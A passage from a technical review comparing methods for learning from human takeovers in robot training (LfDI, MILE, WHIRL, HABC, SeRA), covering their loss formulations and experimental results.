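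| Steps | All takeovers late | 40% early | 40% early, with sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110–114 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 105–109 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 100–104 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 95–99 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 90–94 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Before 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that ignores bad steps, like Sirius, could give each step a weight of 1 − p instead of choosing between full weight and none. For EIL, the natural loss on a step would be

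(1 − p) · max(0, Q − B) + p · max(0, B − Q).

However, as with contradictory labels, Q settles at B unless the loss has a margin. With a margin, Q indicates only whether p is above 0.5, so the soft labels turn back into windows of 15, 5 and 10 steps for the three columns. A logistic loss would preserve the probabilities, because −p log σ(Q − B) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Q − B)) is lowest when σ(Q − B) equals p.

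The labels are accurate only if the assumed lags are. If 40% of takeovers are early but the prior treats them all as late, the labels add up to 15 bad steps per takeover when the true average is 9. It may not be possible to detect this mistake from the log alone, because a strict supervisor who reacts slowly and a lenient one who reacts quickly can take over at the same moment. Staging failures at known times, as Mole and colleagues did in their driving simulator, would provide the missing information. Nobody seems to have tested soft labels of this kind against a fixed window.

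### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues get some of that information from the supervisor. In their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the supervisor rates each takeover from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (the takeover came too late to prevent a crash), either straight away or after data collection ends.

LfDI learns a cost c(s, a) for each step by comparing 30-step stretches of driving. It assumes that a supervisor takes over once the total cost of the last 30 steps exceeds a tolerance, which the rating measures. A stretch that ends in a takeover should therefore have a higher total cost than one that doesn't, if the supervisor's tolerance was no higher during the stretch without a takeover. The model gives the takeover stretch, with total cost C₁, a probability of e^C₁/(e^C₁ + e^C₂) of being worse than the other stretch, with total cost C₂,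 and training raises this probability.

Since only the totals matter, training can put the cost on any of the 30 steps. Ordinary driving also appears in many stretches without takeovers, and those must have low totals. Most of the cost should therefore end up on whatever appears only in the stretches with takeovers. With enough comparisons, the cost function can distinguish a drift from the good driving before it.

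A second loss anchors the costs by training the cost function to output the size of random noise added to the person's actions. The final policy copies the person where human actions are available and chooses low-cost actions everywhere.

This is the most direct comparison with a fixed window. On the highway, LfDI drove almost twice as far as HG-DAgger and seven times as far as Zhu and colleagues' version of EIL. It completed 72% of roundabout runs, 11 percentage points more than either, and earned the highest reward on the humanoid task. All three had similar results at the intersection. The table shows how changes to LfDI affected the highway results.

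| Version | Distance | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Full LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| Without extra, unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |
| With less accurate ratings | 706 | 58% |
| Without the noise loss | 381 | 99% |

LfDI also had the ratings and the noise loss, so replacing the window doesn't explain all of its lead over EIL. The last row shows that comparing stretches wasn't enough without the noise loss. The method also keeps an outer limit of 30 steps. Its rating scale has no option for a takeover before any mistake, so such a takeover would still count as evidence that the preceding stretch was bad.

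### A model of the decision to take over

MILE, the method from Korkmaz and Bıyık, models why the person takes over. The person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if their own action is better by enough to justify the effort, c. If Q(s, a) is the value of an action, the probability of a takeover is

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c),

where a_h is the person's action, a′ is the action they expect from the robot, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

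The log doesn't contain Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so a difference in value equals a difference in log probability under the person's policy π_h. Averaging over what the person might do gives

P(takeover | s) = E_a[Φ(E_a′[log π_h(a | s) − log π_h(a′ | s)] − c)],

where a comes from π_h and a′ comes from the person's mental model of the robot.

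For example, suppose c = 1 and the person would steer left with probability 0.9 and go straight with probability 0.1. The chance of a takeover is about 81% if they expect the robot to go straight and about 14% if they expect it to steer left.

MILE trains two neural networks together, one for π_h and one for the mental model. Half of the loss measures how well they predict whether the person was in control at each step, and the other half measures how well π_h predicts the person's actions. The network for π_h then becomes the robot's new policy.

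The model also learns from steps without a takeover. If it predicts an 81% chance of a takeover and none happens, training either makes going straight more likely under π_h or changes the estimate of what the person expected. Only the first explanation means that going straight was acceptable. To help separate the two on the real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık first trained the mental model on three runs that they had also shown to the participants.

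MILE works better than a window when the driver anticipates a mistake. If the driver takes over at step 95, MILE counts steps 80 to 94 as ones where the driver saw no need to intervene. A late reaction causes errors, though. If the car starts to drift at step 100 and the driver takes over at step 115, MILE counts steps 100 to 114 as decisions to let the car continue, whereas a 15-step window would correctly label them as bad. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will recover.

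Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks, using 15 supervised episodes for three of them and 5 for Lunar Lander. It had the best or joint-best results on all four, matched by HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius in Lunar Lander and by RLIF at inserting a peg. The tests favoured MILE because the simulated supervisors used MILE's own rule to decide when to take over, and the other methods started without the demonstrations they normally use. With demonstrations added in a drawer-opening task, the imitation methods became competitive but levelled off at about the expert's success rate.

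In the next test, a real person supervised a robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little. Sirius ignores a fixed window of steps before each takeover, so the test compares MILE directly with a fixed-window method. But the two methods differ in too many ways for the result to show what effect the window had.

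In another study, with ten people, MILE predicted takeovers better than a neural network without the decision rule, and better than always predicting no takeover. The second baseline is easy to beat, because people intervened 30% to 40% of the time.

Another weak point is that Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort c by hand for each task. On the real robot, c was 70 and the normal curve had a standard deviation of 100. If the person expects the robot's action to be as good as their own, the formula gives Φ(−0.7), or a 24% chance of a takeover. That might suit a robot that needs constant help, but it would predict far too many takeovers for one that mostly works.

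### Predicting the next takeover

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict takeovers and use its predictions to steer the robot away from them. Their system, WHIRL, uses reinforcement learning to train an arm with a 16-joint hand. The operator takes control with a foot pedal, and the log records the pedal's position at every step.

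The network is a world model. From the current state and action, it predicts the next state, the reward, whether the episode will end, and the probability p that the operator will be in control at the next step. Training then discourages the policy from choosing actions with a high p by applying a penalty of 0.4p, on a scale where completing the task is worth 10.

Yin and colleagues keep this penalty out of the reward because p reflects an operator's habits as well as real danger. If the penalty were part of the reward, it would spread to the estimated value of every earlier step, as the −1 does in RLIF.

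Only the last of the robot's own steps before a takeover has a takeover as its target. The arm makes 20 decisions a second, so that step lasts 0.05 seconds. An earlier step gets a high p only if it resembles steps that led directly to takeovers in other runs. This avoids labelling a whole window of good driving as bad, but the method may miss the start of a slow error. If drivers always wait until the car is near the kerb to take over, the predicted risk at step 100 stays low.

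The table compares WHIRL with the same system without the world model. Each robot worked without help during these tests.

| Task | Without the world model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a Lego object | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Open a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, fill it and close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

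The improvement is fairly clear on the first three tasks and less certain on the last two. But the world model also helps the robot estimate future rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the takeover predictions. For the Lego task and the simple drawer task, Yin and colleagues also trained a version that kept the world model but set the takeover penalty to zero. That version needed the operator's help for longer than full WHIRL, and the version with no world model needed it the longest. The takeover predictions therefore seem to speed up training, although this test didn't measure their effect on final success. On the drawer task, full WHIRL needed more help at first, perhaps because the network had seen too few takeovers to predict them well.

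The same operator supervised every condition and knew which method was in use, and each condition had one training run. The operator followed a strict rule of taking over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object, so the experiments don't show how WHIRL would perform with a nervous operator who takes over as a precaution. They also don't include a fixed-window method.

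### Judging old steps by progress

A method can also judge the robot's steps without modelling the person. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, present HABC, which weights each step by the progress it makes. It estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from each state and the number of steps it still needs. When the chance of success is high, the weight depends mainly on speed. At an estimated 90%, an action that brings the robot one step closer to completion gets a weight of 1 before rescaling, and an action that makes no progress gets about 0.28.

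In an episode with takeovers, HABC uses the final outcome to label only the steps after the last takeover. The robot's earlier steps get no outcome label, so HABC neither blames them for the takeover nor credits them with the rescue.

With equal amounts of extra training, HABC raised success on three two-armed tasks from 36% to 60%, 44% to 78%, and 12% to 22%. A version without the speed estimate also beat all the other methods in the comparison. But no experiment changed only the treatment of steps before a takeover, so these results don't show how much that choice helped.

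### Replacing the old actions

As a robot learns from corrections, it may also learn what it should have done in earlier runs. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) uses later versions of a policy to relabel its old steps. The method, SeRA, can revise an action anywhere in the log, so it doesn't require anyone to identify when an error began.

SeRA runs later versions of the policy on each old observation and records the actions they output. If at least ten versions are available and their actions are similar enough, SeRA relabels the step with the newest version's action. Otherwise, it discards that step and the rest of the action chunk.

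The later versions may all be wrong, so SeRA accepts any action at least as close to the relabel as the old action was, rather than training the robot to copy the relabel exactly. Suppose the car steered at 0.2 during a drift, where positive values mean right, and the relabel is −0.3. Any steering value between −0.8 and 0.2 is acceptable. The new policy can find a better correction than the relabel, but it may also keep the old action, which is at the edge of this range.

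This tolerance disappears when the later versions repeat an old mistake. If the relabel is also 0.2, its distance from the old action is zero, so the only acceptable action is 0.2 and SeRA trains the robot to copy the mistake exactly.

Li and colleagues tested several ways of treating the robot's steps, using the same underlying learner, a simulated teacher and five manipulation tasks. Each method collected its own data in one setting, and all methods used the same data in the other. The table shows success rates averaged over the five tasks.

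| Treatment of the robot's own steps | Own data | Same data |
|---|---|---|
| Discard all of them | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Copy all of them, as in IWR | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Copy all except those before a takeover, as in Sirius | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Copy the relabels exactly | 79.2% | 54.8% |
| Discard them but keep human actions from mixed chunks | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| SeRA | 94.7% | 97.0% |

Ignoring the window of steps before each takeover barely improved on copying everything, while discarding all the robot's steps helped a lot, so bad actions were evidently not confined to the window. There may also have been few bad steps before each takeover, because the simulated teacher took over as soon as it detected a robot action that differed too much from its own. Ignoring the window might help more with a slower human supervisor.

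The last two rows differ by 2 to 3 percentage points, which is the fairest measure of relabelling's effect. So most of SeRA's lead over the Sirius-style method comes from not copying the robot's old actions and from making better use of the human ones.

The average gain understates how much the safeguards matter. Without the agreement check, success on a three-piece assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5%. With the check but almost no tolerance around the relabels, it was 36.3%. Training without any relabels gave 97.1%, so relabelling without adequate safeguards was far worse than not relabelling at all.

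Li and colleagues also trained a real robot to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl. SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for the version without relabels and 8 for the basic learner, which discards all mixed chunks. The Sirius-style method did only slightly better than the basic learner. With so few trials, the difference between SeRA and the version without relabels could easily be due to chance.

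### When the model of the person is wrong

LfDI is the clearest test of how a wrong model of the supervisor affects learning. Zhu and colleagues asked their supervisor to aim for a certain level of delay in each run, then asked how late each takeover had really been. The target levels are the less accurate ratings in the table above. Using them raised the share of highway runs that ended in a crash from 34% to 58%, although the takeovers were the same. Even with these ratings, LfDI did better than EIL and HG-DAgger, so an imperfect model of the delay was more useful than a poorly fitting window, at least on this task.

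WHIRL and MILE have not had a comparable test. Yin and colleagues warn that WHIRL may need recalibrating if the operator is much more or much less cautious. For MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, and they leave the effect of mistaken predictions to future work. Such mistakes are probably common early in training, when the supervisor doesn't yet know how the robot behaves. MILE's rule also uses only one state at a time, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls.

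A more flexible model makes fewer assumptions about people but needs more data. In MILE's simulated tests, a neural network without the decision rule learned less from the same few episodes. LfDI used more than 2,200 takeovers for its best result, on the highway, about 800 for the roundabout and about 1,000 for the intersection. The humanoid task needed only 150, but its simulated expert measured the errors precisely.

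Even a very simple model can need a lot of data. Suppose a reviewer watches 25 takeovers and judges that 10 (40%) came before any error. The standard error is about 10 percentage points. In the earlier window model, where a wrongly blamed step and a missed step count equally, the best window is 5 steps if 40% of takeovers are early and zero if 50% are. So 25 takeovers are too few to choose reliably between those windows. Reviewing 100 takeovers would halve the standard error. Doing that separately for five supervisors would mean reviewing 500 takeovers, and repeating at least some of the work as the robot improves.
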